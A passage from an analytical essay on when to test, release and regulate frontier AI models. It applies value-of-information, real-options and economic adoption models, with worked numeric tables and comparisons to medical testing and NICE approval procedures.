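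Researchers disagree on whether γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and say that explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of around 30. If the high estimates are right, the prospect of better science is a reason to be less careful now, as long as society can still reverse course.

Irreversibility favors caution. Adding the constraint that society cannot remove toxin that has already built up made consuming less today more attractive, because it reduced the risk of being stuck with too much toxin later. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, better information lowered the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 1, better information changed the best level only when the constraint was binding. With γ = 2, better information and the constraint had opposite effects, and the net result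 depended on how good the information was.

For AI, this means that "we will understand these systems better in two years" is an incomplete argument for holding back. It is strong for a step like publishing weights, where irreversibility dominates, but much weaker for deciding how many people may use a hosted model, since a developer who expects better safeguards soon might reasonably accept somewhat more exposure today. Gollier and Treich later wrote that, because of these other effects, the general advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis.

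### Should legislators wait?

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, applies real options to AI legislation. Legislators who do not pass a bill today can still pass one later, when they know where the problems are. Rinehart argues that this flexibility is valuable, and that rushing to give companies certainty through badly designed state laws could leave everyone worse off. Existing rules would still apply to AI in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases.

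In the example's terms, Rinehart claims that a premature rule would be expensive and that existing law keeps remaining control high. Both claims would favor waiting if true. They are fairly convincing for harms such as discrimination by hiring software, where a court can order a company to change its product and compensate the victims.

Rinehart, however, considers only the irreversibility of rules. The article gives existential risk a sentence or two, in which Rinehart recommends federal action over state laws and says that detection matters more than prevention. But detection helps only while some control remains, and little remains once a company has published a model's weights. Rinehart could answer that few AI bills concern such steps, which is a good reason to judge each bill separately but does not justify waiting on the few that do.

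Detection also needs people who know what to look for. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but immediately build their ability to regulate. Governments would protect whistleblowers, expand government testing, improve security against theft of weights, hire many more experts, and require developers to report on their models and publish safety policies. Their central argument is that recruiting specialists and setting up secure ways to share information take years, so a government that starts only once the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

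Preparation increases remaining control, the share of the loss a government can still prevent once it learns the truth. Suppose that share is only 40 percent for an unprepared government. Waiting would then be worth 1.9, less than the 3 from passing the rule now. If preparation raised remaining control to 80 percent, waiting would be worth 3.9. Preparation would therefore be worth up to 0.9, the improvement over passing the rule now.

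Winter and Bullock go much further, saying that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation because the stakes are so high. The example doesn't support that. Even perfect preparation would make waiting worth only 4.9, so preparation could not be worth more than 1.9. A larger possible loss would not change this limit, because passing the rule now would prevent that loss too.

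Their best answer is that early rules often fail. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If an early rule would prevent only half of the loss, passing it now is worth 0.5 and preparation is worth 2.0, a figure that does grow with the size of the loss. So the case for spending huge sums on preparation depends on both the stakes and how badly early rules would work.

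Winter and Bullock also consider the objection that a government with new powers will start to find reasons to use them. This is a serious problem for any argument from options, since an option is valuable only if its holder uses it well. They reply that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that the powers they propose give officials little to abuse. For example, an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, because a government could use these against its opponents.

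The opposite failure, in which the government never uses its new abilities, gets less attention. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) admits that people may not agree on when AI is advanced enough to make regulation imperative. Without some agreement, preparing to regulate could turn into waiting indefinitely. One remedy Winter and Bullock suggest is a conditional rule, which legislators pass in advance but takes effect only when a specified event occurs.

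Deregulation can also be hard to reverse. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passes so few laws (only 27 in 2023) that it would have been unlikely to repeal such a ban or replace it with federal rules soon. The concern that early regulation closes off options therefore also applies to a ten-year ban on regulating.

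Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, take a different approach, which is to make the rules themselves easier to change. They treat regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, and say that policymakers should monitor the results and be willing to reopen their decisions. Because the harm could be close to existential, they also think policymakers should lean toward caution. (Another of their methods, break-even analysis, is useful when nobody can estimate the probability of harm.)

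The option to abandon a rule strengthens the case for passing it early. Suppose legislators repeal the rule after one period if the system turns out to be safe, and society then recovers half of the cost. Passing the rule now is then worth 3.95 instead of 3, and waiting is better only if remaining control is above 81 percent, rather than 62 percent. Real options therefore do not inherently favor waiting to regulate, though reading Rinehart alone might suggest that they do.

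However, this works only if legislators repeal rules that turn out to be unnecessary. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. The European Union's AI Act lets officials update many details but fixes some of its core definitions. If the chance that legislators will repeal an unnecessary rule is only one in five, the figure of 81 percent falls to about 66 percent, close to the figure for a rule that can't be repealed. Rules that might change at any time also create the legal uncertainty that, according to Rinehart, companies lobby to avoid.

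Gibson and Tang could reply that legislators can write the law so that the rule lapses on a fixed date unless they renew it. That would avoid the difficulty of repeal and give companies a date to plan for. But a rule that was still needed could then lapse because legislators failed to agree on renewing it.

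## A worked comparison of the stages

Choosing at which stage to check a model requires both value-of-information and real-options analysis, because the answer depends on how accurate the test is at each stage and how much control is left. A single formula can combine the two.

### The formula for one stage

If a developer would go ahead without a check, running one changes the outcome only if it flags a problem and the developer stops. This can happen in two ways.

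The probability that the system is dangerous and the check catches it is *p* × *s*, the prior times the sensitivity. Stopping then prevents *cL*, where *L* is the possible loss and *c* is remaining control. But the developer also has to write off *w*, the money and work it has put into a system it will no longer use, so the gain is *cL* − *w*.

Alternatively, the system may be safe and the flag a false alarm. This has a probability of (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. The developer then gives up the benefit *B* and writes off *w* as well. The check also has a cost, *k*, whatever it finds. Compared with going ahead unchecked, it therefore gains

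*p*·*s*·(*cL* − *w*) − (1 − *p*)·*f*·(*B* + *w*) − *k*.

With full control and nothing to write off, this is the earlier calculation for a single check.

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a closely related score from medicine called net benefit, which is the share of patients a test correctly flags minus a weighted share it wrongly flags. The weight depends on the patient's risk threshold. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer, but not below, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. The formula for AI adds remaining control and the write-off, which change from stage to stage.

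The table keeps the prior of 5 percent, the benefit of 10 and the loss of 100. The other figures are invented but follow the usual pattern, in which tests improve over a model's life while control declines.

| Stage | *s* | *f* | *c* | *w* | *k* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.50 |
| After training | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.05 |
| Before release | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.72 |
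| After release | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

For the check after training, the sum is 0.05 × 0.7 × 94 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 11 − 0.2, or about 2.05. This check does best even though two of the others are more accurate, because almost all of the loss can still be prevented when its result arrives.

The check before training is the weak check from earlier. Its gain of −0.5 assumes that the developer acts on a flag, but a sensible developer would ignore the flag. Ranking the checks by sensitivity times remaining control, the simple version of Collingridge's dilemma, would put this check above the check after release, since it could prevent 30 percent of the expected loss rather than 19 percent. False alarms reverse that order because the check before training stops one safe system in five, compared with one in fifty for the check after release.

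Stopping late also requires stronger evidence, because it is worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeds (*B* + *w*) / (*B* + *cL*), and this threshold rises as control falls.

| Stage | Probability of danger that justifies stopping | Probability of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| After training | 10.5% | 26.9% |
| Before release | 13.8% | 34.5% |
| After release | 40.0% | 71.4% |

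So a 30 percent probability of danger would justify holding this model back before release but not withdrawing it afterwards, when withdrawal would save only a fifth of the loss.

### What would reverse the ranking

Remaining control before release is 70 percent in the table. If it were above 78 percent, the check before release would have a larger gain than the check after training. This break-even figure comes from setting the two gains equal and solving for *c*. Control is hard to estimate, but to choose between these two checks, the developer only has to judge whether it is above 78 percent.

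That depends mostly on where the harm would come from. If the main worry is misuse by the public, little can go wrong before release. At 95 percent control, the check before release would gain 2.72 and easily be the best option. If the worry is that the model could do damage while staff are using it or be stolen from the company, control may be well below 70 percent and the developer should check earlier. A model that poses both dangers may need a different check for each.

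The check after release would be the best option only if the developer kept at least 52 percent control. A company that hosts its own model might keep that much for harms that build up slowly. With published weights, control is roughly zero, and acting on a flag would leave the developer worse off by 0.42, including the cost of the check. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends monitoring such models after release to guide the development of the next generation, a decision the evidence can still change. It also advises developers to estimate, before development starts, how much more dangerous a model would be if someone removed its safeguards. A check that tests only the safeguarded model could easily miss this extra danger.

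Modest changes in accuracy would also move the check before release into first place. Raising its sensitivity from 80 to 90 percent would be just enough, and so would halving its false-alarm rate, which would bring its gain to 2.14. The order of the two middle stages is therefore fragile, but both lead the other two stages by a much wider margin.

The prior matters most for the check before training. At a prior of 8 percent, a flag from this check raises the probability of danger to 11.5 percent, above the threshold, so the check becomes worth 0.46. The check after training is still better, with a gain of 4.05. The check before training is worth running only for priors between about 6.6 and 10.1 percent, though a better test would be worth running over a wider range.

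Doctors use the same idea. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain that a tuberculosis test is worth running only when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds, a method they credit to Pauker and Kassirer. They review a study of patients with HIV in which doctors' choices implied a testing range of about 8 to 97 percent for stable hospital patients, but 0.08 to 23 percent for unstable ones, who have more to lose from a missed diagnosis.

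Their review also warns about asking people for their thresholds directly. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and its treatment suggest treating at a 2 to 3 percent probability of disease, while most doctors say they would wait for 20 to 50 percent. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. A developer that asks its managers what probability of danger would make them stop might find a similar gap, and should then look for what the calculation or the managers have missed.

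### Planning a check can justify starting

Above the 9.1 percent threshold, stopping is better than going ahead unchecked, so a check has to beat stopping. A developer who plans to run the check after training, and will act on the result, should start training at any prior up to about 20 percent. At 15 percent, for example, training and then checking is worth 2.2, while going ahead unchecked is worth −6.5.

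Training is now a way to buy an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for companies adopting AI, which can deploy it at once, wait, or pay for a limited pilot and decide later. It repeats a warning from earlier work on real options that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if the downside is limited and there is a real decision to make later. Both conditions are hard to meet here. The argument for starting at 15 percent fails if the developer would release the model anyway after spending so much on it, or if the training run could itself cause a disaster.

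### Adding a second check

Suppose the developer runs the check after training, then runs the check before release on every system that passed. Adding this second check loses 0.10, although it gains 1.72 when it is the only check.

A calculation for 1,000 systems, of which 50 are dangerous, shows why. The check after training catches 35 of the dangerous systems and passes the other 15, along with 855 of the 950 safe ones. The check before release then catches 12 of those 15, which gains 69 each, or 828. But it also stops about 68 safe systems, which loses 11 each, or 752, and running it on 870 systems subtracts another 174. The total is −98, or about −0.10 for each of the original 1,000 systems.

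By the second check, most of the danger is gone, but most of the safe systems remain and could be stopped by mistake. Halving the check's false-alarm rate to 4 percent would spare 34 safe systems and turn the loss of 0.10 into a gain of 0.28. Catching all 15 dangerous systems, with the original false-alarm rate, would gain only 0.11. A developer adding a second check should therefore often work on reducing its false alarms first.

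Medical testing has the same problem. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe work showing that an extra test can make a whole sequence perform worse. They also call it a strong assumption that two tests make independent errors.

Shared misses reduce the value of the second check. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, if two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among the cases the first one passed. In the worst case, the check before release would catch all 35 of the dangerous systems the developer had already stopped, and only 5 of the 15 that got through. Its overall sensitivity would still be 80 percent, so testing it separately would not reveal the shared misses. Even with the lower false-alarm rate, the second check has to catch about 8 of the 15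 to break even.

Shared false alarms have the opposite effect, because the check after training has already stopped many of the safe systems that the check before release would flag. Suppose the check before release keeps its original false-alarm rate of 8 percent and would flag 30 percent of the safe systems that the earlier check flagged. It would then flag only 5.6 percent of the other safe systems, and adding it would gain 0.13.

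For AI, the bigger worry is that both checks will miss the same problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that a single safety technique might fail 1 percent of the time, while a stack of such techniques could reduce the chance of total failure to one in ten billion, but only if their failures are unrelated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself. A developer that uses AI to run both checks would probably gain more from making the second one different in kind, for example by using human attackers, than from making it slightly more accurate.

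### What the example leaves out

- **Repairs.** Stopping means abandoning the system. In practice a developer can often retrain it or add safeguards, which makes a false alarm much cheaper.
- **Benefits already received.** By the time a check after release raises a false alarm, users have had some of the benefit. If they have had half, the gain from that check rises from 0.53 to 0.62.
- **Evidence for later models.** A result that comes too late for one model may still improve the next. This favors late checks, especially for a company that releases models often.
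- **Changes over time.** The prior stays at 5 percent until a check reports, although experience with other models could change it.
- **Rivals.** The value of stopping is still 0, whatever competitors do.
- **Uncertainty about the inputs.** The developer knows the prior, the error rates and remaining control exactly. No real developer does.

### The nearest established procedure

Health services have to decide whether to fund a new treatment before the evidence is complete. In *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) worked out a procedure for NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England. NICE can approve a treatment, reject it, or recommend it "only in research", which means patients can get it only by joining a study. The procedure also considers "approval with research",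 in which everyone eligible gets the treatment while a study continues.

It consists of seven questions, most of which have a counterpart for AI:

| For a treatment | For an AI system |
|---|---|
| Is it worth its cost on average? | Does releasing it have a positive expected value? |
| Does approval commit money or health that the NHS cannot recover? | Is the next step hard to undo, like publishing weights? |
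| Might more research be worthwhile? | Could another test change the decision? |
| Can the research go on after approval? | Can testers get the same evidence after release? |
| Will other uncertainties resolve with time? | Is a better test or a replacement model coming soon? |
| Is the research worth its cost? | Is the test worth its cost, given when it will report? |
| Is early approval worth more than it gives up? | Is full release now worth more than limited use until the results arrive? |

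Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016) give a shorter version of the procedure in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies with, without, or only in research*, where they call cost-effectiveness necessary but not sufficient for approval.

Two of the 2012 case studies show why. Twelve months of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, appeared to be the best treatment for certain acute heart patients, but the probability that it was best was only 52 percent. The most valuable evidence was a better estimate of its effect on deaths. That would take a randomised trial, which doctors would probably consider unethical once every patient could have the drug. Claxton and colleagues measured the options in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. Compared with approving the drug, restricting it to research would gain about 1,300 QALYs if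 the trial took two years but lose 4,700 if it took seven. The break-even point was three years, and even a one-year trial would not justify the restriction if it had only a 50 percent chance of reporting. They concluded that approval was more appropriate.

The other case is enhanced external counterpulsation, a treatment for chronic angina that requires special machines. Even if research could continue after approval, limiting the treatment to research was better than approving it, provided the results arrived within nine years. The NHS cannot get its money back for the machines, and an average patient's health gains take 14 years to make up for the initial cost. Patients with a chronic illness can also start treatment later, whereas a patient having a heart attack cannot wait for a trial.

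Frontier AI resembles the angina case more closely. Most people who don't get a new model this month can use it next month, so a delay postpones much of the benefit rather than destroying it. Publishing the weights is an irrecoverable commitment, like buying the machines. Testers can keep studying a model after release, so for AI the main reason to delay release is usually that the developer will no longer be able to act on the evidence, and only sometimes that the evidence will become impossible to collect.

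The timing of research also matters for frontier AI. In one scenario for clopidogrel, a new drug makes it obsolete after five years, so research on it is worthwhile only if it produces results quickly. Companies replace frontier models much faster than that, so a long study of one model's quirks may be worth little. A study of a training method keeps its value if the next model will share that method.

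Research-only use is harder to copy for frontier AI. Its counterpart would be use by staff or a small group of outside testers, but an AI system in limited use could harm people far outside that group, whereas a drug trial mostly exposes the people who take part. This difference matters most when some evidence will come only from widespread use. Claxton and colleagues show that, in such cases, approval with research can be right even for a treatment that does more harm than good on average, if the knowledge is valuable enough. Applying that conclusion to a frontier model would be reckless without some limit on the possible loss.

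The NHS also has a common unit of health benefit, the QALY, and a price for it. The case studies assume that spending £20,000 to £30,000 on one treatment deprives other patients of about one QALY, so an analyst can compare a drug with a machine. AI has no equivalent unit or price. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists, among its unsolved problems, how to get developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk more consistently, so that outsiders can compare them. NICE also does not profit from the treatments it approves, whereas an AI developer that decides on its own release profits from that release.

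Approval with research is hard to enforce in health and would probably be harder to enforce in AI. Claxton and colleagues found that NICE had no credible way to enforce it, because withdrawing a useful treatment when the manufacturer had not done the promised study would harm patients. A regulator that lets a company release a model on condition of further testing would face the same difficulty once millions of people relied on the model.

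## Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the running example, waiting one period is worth 7.6 if the developer learns the truth in that time. If the developer learns nothing, waiting is worth 3.6, less than the 4.5 from going ahead at once. So an analyst has to know where the evidence will come from before recommending a delay.

During a pause, people can still learn by waiting. Researchers may finish a better test, for example, or a slow harm from models already in use may come to light. But a pause stops learning by doing, which requires someone to scale the technology up or use it more widely. A developer who depends on evidence from wider use may therefore learn nothing during a pause.

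Since 2023, economists have published several models of how quickly to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. Their recommendations range from waiting decades to speeding up adoption, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about learning.

### If time brings the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that all learning comes from waiting. In their model, each sector of an economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of them cannot switch back.

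Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it strikes at a random time, at a constant rate λ per year, so every quiet year is mildly reassuring. After *t* quiet years, the odds of a disaster have shrunk by a factor of e^(−λt). A planner should switch a sector to the new technology when

gain from using it now > chance of disaster now × chance of getting stuck × lifetime cost of getting stuck.

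The gain from switching grows as the new technology improves relative to the old, and the chance of disaster falls as time passes without one. Sectors where the damage would be small therefore switch first. Each time the probability of disaster halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much potential damage, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

In a numerical example from Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the new one improves by 2.6 percent, and people discount the future at 4 percent. The initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser misuses. A disaster, if there is one, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. It does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new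 technology cannot switch back. With these figures, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the same figures are put into their formula, no sector switches for the first 18 years, half have switched by year 35, and the rest follow within another eight years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Surprisingly, faster improvement delays full adoption, because it increases the damage if the disaster comes and because a short delay loses little of the benefits' total value when most of them lie far in the future. The first sectors still switch earlier, in about year 9, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. The slower full adoption depends on the assumption that damage grows in step with capability and exceeds the benefits.

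The 40-year figure follows largely from the guess that a disaster would take an average of 20 years to become apparent, so it should not be read as advice about AI. If the average were one year and everything else stayed the same, full adoption would take about seven years.

A deeper problem is that learning in this model does not depend on use. During the first 18 years of the example, nobody uses the new technology, yet the probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, saying that people can recognise many misuses without a full rollout. That is plausible for weaknesses that researchers can find in a laboratory, but much less so for harms that depend on what millions of people do with a system. They list learning from early adoption as a subject for future work.

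### If only use brings the evidence

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and asks what changes if harms are discovered only through use. In each of the model's two periods, a planner chooses how many potential users get the AI system. If the system is harmful, the probability of finding out in the first period equals the share of people using it, so the planner learns nothing if no one uses it and knows the truth by the second period if everyone does.

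Suppose the system gains 10 in each period if it is safe and loses 100 in each period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 80 percent as much as the first. With no learning at all, release is worthwhile up to the familiar 9.1 percent probability of danger. Now suppose that use reveals the truth and that the planner can withdraw the system. With a prior of *p*, releasing it to everyone is worth

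(10 − 110*p*) + 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *p*).

The first bracket is the expected result of the first period, and the rest is the gain from continuing if the system turns out to be safe. The total is positive up to a prior of 15.3 percent. Between 9.1 and 15.3 percent, the planner should accept an expected loss now to learn whether the system is worth keeping.

In Gans's notation, the limit is (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* is the damage before subtracting the benefit (110 here), and δ is the weight on the second period. The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the draft imply a plus sign. The direction of the result is the same with either sign.

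The table applies Gans's payoffs to four cases. It assumes that where time brings the evidence, one period is enough to learn the truth.

| Source of evidence | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Everyone below 15.3%, nobody above | Everyone below 5.3%, some people up to 10.6%, nobody above |
| Time | Everyone below 9.1%, otherwise wait | Everyone below 5.3%, otherwise wait |

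(These limits are higher than the 2 percent found earlier for a developer who could wait, because here waiting gives up a whole period's benefit rather than a fifth of it.)

If release is reversible, the prospect of learning from use is a reason to release faster, while evidence that arrives with time doesn't change today's decision. If release is irreversible, the prospect of either kind of evidence makes an optimistic planner more careful. But a planner who expects to learn only from use has to release the system to some users to learn anything. At a prior probability of harm of 8 percent, the best choice is to release it to about 59 percent of users. A wider release would make the planner more likely to discover the harm, but would also leave more people stuck with it.

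Gans's case for speed is limited because the possibility of learning never raises the acceptable prior by more than a factor of 1 + δ, which is less than two. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the limit for a reversible release would rise only from about 1.0 to 1.8 percent. The planner also has to survive the first period, notice the harm and be able to stop it. Gans has in mind harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which resemble the harms of earlier information technology. The argument is fairly strong for these harms and supports offering a hosted model widely while watching what happens, but it gives little support to publishing weights.

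### Trying a system on a few people first

When a release is reversible, the planner in Gans's model serves either everyone or nobody, because each additional user adds the same amount to the chance of discovering harm. In practice, a system's first thousand users probably reveal more about harm than the thousand who join after the first million.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build their model around this. A developer can release an algorithm to a limited number of people in the first period, then release it fully or withdraw it in the second. The probability that the trial produces useful information is

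(number of users / κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α is less than 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 100 users has a 10 percent chance of producing information, and one with 2,500 users has a 50 percent chance. Because the first few users add so much, some trial is worthwhile whenever full release looks harmful on average but good results could still change the decision. (The model leaves out the fixed costs of setting up a trial.) The best size depends on how much the information is likely to be worth later, compared with the expected harm from each extra user now.

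An unregulated developer bears only a small part of the harm to the public, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is also more optimistic than society. The developer therefore runs too large a trial, or skips the trial and releases the algorithm to everyone.

The usual remedy in economics is a tax equal to the harm. If the developer pays after the harm occurs, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and goes ahead. If it pays in advance, the regulator has to adjust the tax for the developer's beliefs, and the developer can lower its bill by pretending to be more pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule avoids both problems. The regulator either permits full release or limits the developer to a trial of a set size, then approves or withdraws the algorithm depending on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every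 developer in the model wants at least as many users as the regulator allows.

The conclusion is less settled than it appears in the 2026 version. In the 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and recommended combining testing with liability for harm. The case for a trial is the same in both versions, but the case for relying on approval alone depends on details of the model.

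A trial also has to be small in harm as well as in users. Return to the running example, with its prior of 5 percent and a single gain or loss. Suppose a trial with a tenth of the users takes one period and reveals the truth. If a tenth of the users means a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the possible loss, the trial is worth

0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.29.

That is almost as good as the 7.6 from waiting to learn the truth, and far better than releasing immediately. But if a single trial user could cause the whole loss, for example by using the system to build a weapon, the trial would be worth only 2.79 and the developer should skip it. The trial beats immediate release only if it exposes society to less than about 66 percent of the possible loss.

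Guerreiro and colleagues cite the real case of Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. They describe it as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment. They say that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product for this reason. A restricted release shows how the model behaves in real work but reveals much less about misuse, because the people most likely to misuse the model do not have access.

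They also consider irreversible releases and conclude that a trial then has no purpose, so the regulator should allow algorithms that look beneficial on average and forbid the rest. This conclusion is too strong because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which also removes the option of extending the release to more people. Even if the trial users can never be cut off, their experience can help the regulator decide about everyone else. Gans's model keeps this option, so a partial release can be best there even when it is irreversible.

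### When the developer knows more than the regulator

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator sees all the available evidence, but a developer sees its own test results first, and a regulator may not even know what kind of evidence the developer is collecting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study this problem for a technology whose scale can only increase. In their model, the firm learns only by doing, as it scales up the technology. It also learns more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society would like.

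They show that learning can then make society worse off. Suppose a developer bears only half of the loss of 100. As calculated earlier, it goes ahead if the probability of danger is below 16.7 percent, while society's limit is 9.1 percent. At a prior of 18 percent, both would stop. Now suppose the developer runs a weak test that usually finds nothing, and a clean result lowers the probability to 15 percent. The developer then goes ahead, with an expected gain of 1 for itself and an expected loss of 6.5 for society. The test catches some dangerous systems, but a clean result is about 96 percent likely, so society loses about 6.3 on average, compared with nothing if the test had not been run.

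Koh and Sanguanmoo use "weak optimism" to describe a firm whose confidence grows fast enough to keep it going but too slowly to justify going on from society's point of view. This arises naturally when harms are rare and extreme, because each month without a disaster is slightly more evidence of safety. They contrast it with the claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that gradual release and learning from experience are the best way to make AI safe. Experience does provide evidence, but a developer that bears too little of the risk may act on too little evidence.

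Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how the firm learns. For each policy, they find the way of learning that would be worst for society, then choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a tax would give society 8 if the firm learns in a helpful way and −20 if it learns in a harmful way, while a limit on scale would give 4 and 0. The limit has the better guarantee because its worst result is 0 rather than −20, even though the tax does better if the firm learns in a helpful way.

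The resulting policy is a limit on scale, with no extra tax on growth below it. Below the limit, the firm can respond to bad news. Because it is more willing to take risks than the regulator, any news that makes it want to stop would also make the regulator want to stop. At the limit, the firm has to stop however optimistic it is, which protects society from weak optimism. The limit rises when the regulator's own evidence improves, so a regulator with little expertise has to hold a good technology back for longer.

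Planning for the worst case is pessimistic, and Koh and Sanguanmoo write that they do not think it is often a good guide to policy. They argue that it is justified here because the worst case is realistic and can be extremely bad. A more serious limitation is that a firm in their model learns nothing by waiting, which rules out by assumption the reason for delay that Acemoglu and Lensman rely on.

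### A speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, evidence can arrive because the technology has grown, because time has passed, or only after both. For example, a side effect might appear only among many users and only after a year. The firm chooses a path, which sets the technology's scale at each date. As before, scale can never go down.

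When a firm cannot scale back, going slower today keeps open the option to halt at a smaller scale tomorrow. Suppose a firm can stay idle or operate at half or full scale today, and tomorrow can only stay at that level or grow. At full scale, each period brings a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Both amounts are halved at half scale. The prior probability of danger is 8 percent, and tomorrow counts for 80 percent as much as today. The table compares two possible sources of evidence.

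| Scale today | Value if time reveals the truth | Value if only half scale or more reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.36 | 0.96 |
| Half | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| Full | 2.16 | 2.16 |

A firm at full scale learns the truth tomorrow but can't act on it, while a firm at half scale can stay there if the news is bad, which limits tomorrow's loss to 50. Not starting is better still if the firm would learn the truth just by waiting. But if the firm has to operate at some scale to get the evidence, half scale is the best of the three choices and not starting is the worst.

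A regulator using an adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for each date. To find that maximum, the regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. The limit rises when the evidence is good and stays the same when it is bad. The gap between the current scale and the next limit is the most the firm can grow in one period. The firm can grow more slowly without penalty.

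The paper's Theorem 1 states that this speed limit has the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns beyond what the regulator knows and however much more willing it is to take risks. The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology itself, because the firm might know nothing extra. It then shows that the speed limit always does at least that well. If the firm grows more slowly than the limit allows, it must have private reasons to be careful, and a slowdown that is worthwhile for a risk-loving firm is also worthwhile for society.

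Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A rule has much less effect on a firm that expects the regulator to rewrite it halfway through. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, then among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. Under any of the others, there could come a point where some alternative would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

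These are strong results about the form of a limit, but they do not say what the limit should be. To calculate it, the regulator still needs a prior, an estimate of the gains and losses, and some idea of what each step up in scale would reveal. For AI, even the measure of scale is uncertain. A limit on the number of users does not prevent a company from training a more dangerous model, and a limit on computing power does not capture improvements in algorithms. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. (They also note a separate reason to go slowly, which is that researchers may use the time to make the technology safer.)

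They judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, since more powerful systems have not done significant harm and further scaling has taught people a great deal. The second reason is convincing, because much of what people now know about these systems came from building and using them. The absence of serious harm is weaker evidence, because at the learning rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without a disaster would lower a 20 percent probability of disaster only to about 18 percent. A developer who treated those years as proof of safety would be an example of weak optimism.

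### Where will the evidence come from?

The models reach different conclusions about AI in general largely because different harms are discovered in different ways. An analyst can avoid much of this disagreement by considering each harm separately and asking what would reveal it.

| Source of evidence | Example of a harm | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the present scale | Gradual loss of skills among users of existing models | Before the next commitment, after a wait with a fixed end |
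| Laboratory study | The model can explain how to make a known poison | After training and before staff use |
| Limited use | Unwanted behaviour during long tasks | Before public release, after staff use or a small trial |
| Wide use | Effects on schools, elections or jobs | After release, with growth in steps and the ability to withdraw |

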